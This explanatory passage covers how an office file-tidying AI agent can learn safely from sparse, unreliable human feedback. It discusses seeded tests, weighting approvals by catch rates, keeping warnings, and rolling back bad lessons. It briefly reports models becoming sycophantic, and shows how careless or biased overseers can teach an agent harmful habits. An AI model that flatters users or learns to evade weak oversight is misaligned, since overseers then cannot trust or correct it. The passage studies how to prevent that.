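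Human feedback may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through each training stage of fully open models and found that it arose mainly before training on people's preferences began. User ratings could still strengthen it afterwards, as OpenAI thinks they did.

### Treating silence as missing data

The simplest defence is to learn nothing from silence. In Suhr and Artzi's game, an action without feedback produced no training example unless the system could assign it feedback from one of the next eight actions. Assigning later feedback in this way raised the share of actions with feedback from 63% to 82% without increasing the error rate, which was about 7%. The method suited the game because people watched every move and often waited to see where the agent was going. It would not suit an agent that renamed eight files before a user flagged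 a missing price list, because the flag is not evidence about the renaming.

An agent that ignores silence still needs approvals to learn from. People who volunteer feedback on an office tool may mostly complain, and an agent trained only on their complaints would learn to treat nearly everything as harmful. But discarding complaints can make an agent less accurate. When Suhr and Artzi trained a version of their agent without negative feedback, it was 76.8% accurate in the fourth round, compared with 81.0% for the full version. The file-tidying agent can get approvals from answered requests.

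If the operator knows the flagging rate, they can divide the number of flags by it to estimate the number of harms. In the opening example, 24 ÷ 0.6 and 6 ÷ 0.15 both give 40, which shows that the agent has not improved. The second estimate is rough, because there could easily have been four or nine flags by chance instead of six, which would give 27 or 60 harms. The operator has to estimate the flagging rate from decoy documents or the random review, because seeded tests measure only replies to requests.

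### Weighting answers by reliability

When the person answers a request, the operator can use the catch rate from seeded tests to update the estimated chance that the action is harmful. If c is the catch rate and w is the share of harmless actions the person wrongly rejects, an approval multiplies the odds of harm by (1 − c) ÷ (1 − w), and a rejection multiplies them by c ÷ w. The table starts from an 8% chance of harm, the average for the 20 daily requests in the budget example, and sets w at 1%.

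| Catch rate | Chance of harm after an approval | Chance of harm after a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7% | 87% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 81% |
| 15% | 6.9% | 57% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 30% |

An approval from an employee who catches 15% of harmful actions should barely change the agent's estimate, but a rejection from the same employee is still strong evidence, provided wrong rejections are rare. Giving both answers the same low weight would lose much of the evidence from rejections. If the employee starts rejecting 7% of requests at random, c and w are both 7% and neither answer provides any information.

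The catch rate is uncertain. If the employee passes 10 of a month's 20 seeded tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and the agent should use 30% when it learns from approvals. Including older tests adds data but hides a decline. If the rate fell steadily from 60% to 15% over six months, the six-month average would be about 38%, two and a half times the current rate.

A system can also learn to track a person's reliability from past results. When Mou and colleagues delivered those results to their system only every ten cases, its accuracy fell by at most 0.21 percentage points. Their sequences were only 50 cases long, so this is weak evidence about a decline over months. They also warn that an employer could use records of reliability to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only to decide who should handle a case.

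Weighting fails when mistakes are related. If the employee approves a price list because it looks old, ten such approvals reflect one mistaken assumption, and the agent should not count them as ten independent pieces of evidence. Adding overseers may not help either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that random errors average out over many answers, but a lasting shift in one direction does not. If shared working conditions cause the shift, the raters may all agree. The paper's hypothesis, still to be tested, is that stress changes what paid raters prefer. In an office, every overseer might approve more at the end of a busy quarter, and comparing them with each other would not reveal the shift.

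### Preserving warnings and undoing bad lessons

Silence should never cancel a warning. The system can store confirmed warnings separately from the rest of what the agent learns, and keep each one until somebody deliberately withdraws it. The drawback is that mistaken warnings accumulate. At 20 requests a day, an employee who wrongly rejected 1% of harmless actions would add about 46 of them in a year of 250 working days. Correct warnings also go out of date, for example when the sales team adopts a new price list.

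The operator can therefore give each warning a review date, on which the agent asks whether it still applies. If nobody answers, the warning stays. An employee who also correctly rejected 0.8 actions a day would create about 246 warnings a year in total, so reviewing each one a year later would use about one request a day. The number of daily requests would grow as warnings accumulated, unless the system merged similar ones.

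Slower learning only partly helps when nobody knows how reliable the answers are. It gives random errors time to cancel out, but it only delays the effect of errors that are all in the same direction. If each approval counts for half as much, 20 careless approvals do as much damage as ten would at full weight. When an employee starts missing seeded tests, the first step is to stop the agent's learning. This prevents further damage but doesn't correct mistakes the agent has already learned.

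To undo bad lessons, the operator needs a record of who gave each answer, when, and what the request showed. Suhr and Artzi retrained their agent from scratch on all its data after every round. An operator who did the same could remove or down-weight every approval the employee gave since last doing well on the seeded tests. If the agent keeps its lessons in an external memory, the operator can delete the rules that came from those approvals. Without such records, the only option may be to restore an older version, as OpenAI did, which also removes the good lessons learned since then.

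### When flagging depends on the harm itself

None of these corrections works if the harms that people miss differ from the ones they report. Suppose half of the harmful kinds of action leave a visible trace and people flag those 30% of the time, but nobody notices the other half. The average flagging rate is still 15%. An agent that used this correct average would put the chance that a kind of action is harmful at 16% after ten unflagged actions and 0.03% after 50. The actual chance is 34% after ten, and it never falls below 33%, however many more actions go unflagged.

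Separate flagging rates for each kind of harm would help, but the operator can estimate them only for harms that somebody recognises. Seeded tests have the same limitation, because the operator writes them from known cases. The employee can pass every test while the agent learns that archiving price lists is safe.

The operator can limit the damage by keeping the agent's estimated chance of harm from falling below what the random review supports, even when nobody complains. If a review of 300 archived files finds no harm, for example, the agent should still assume a harm rate of at least about 1%. Even that limit depends on the reviewers recognising the harm. Where nobody is likely to notice the harm in time, a fixed rule is safer than learning. The file-tidying agent could leave alone any file that someone has opened in the past month, however many similar files it has archived without complaint.
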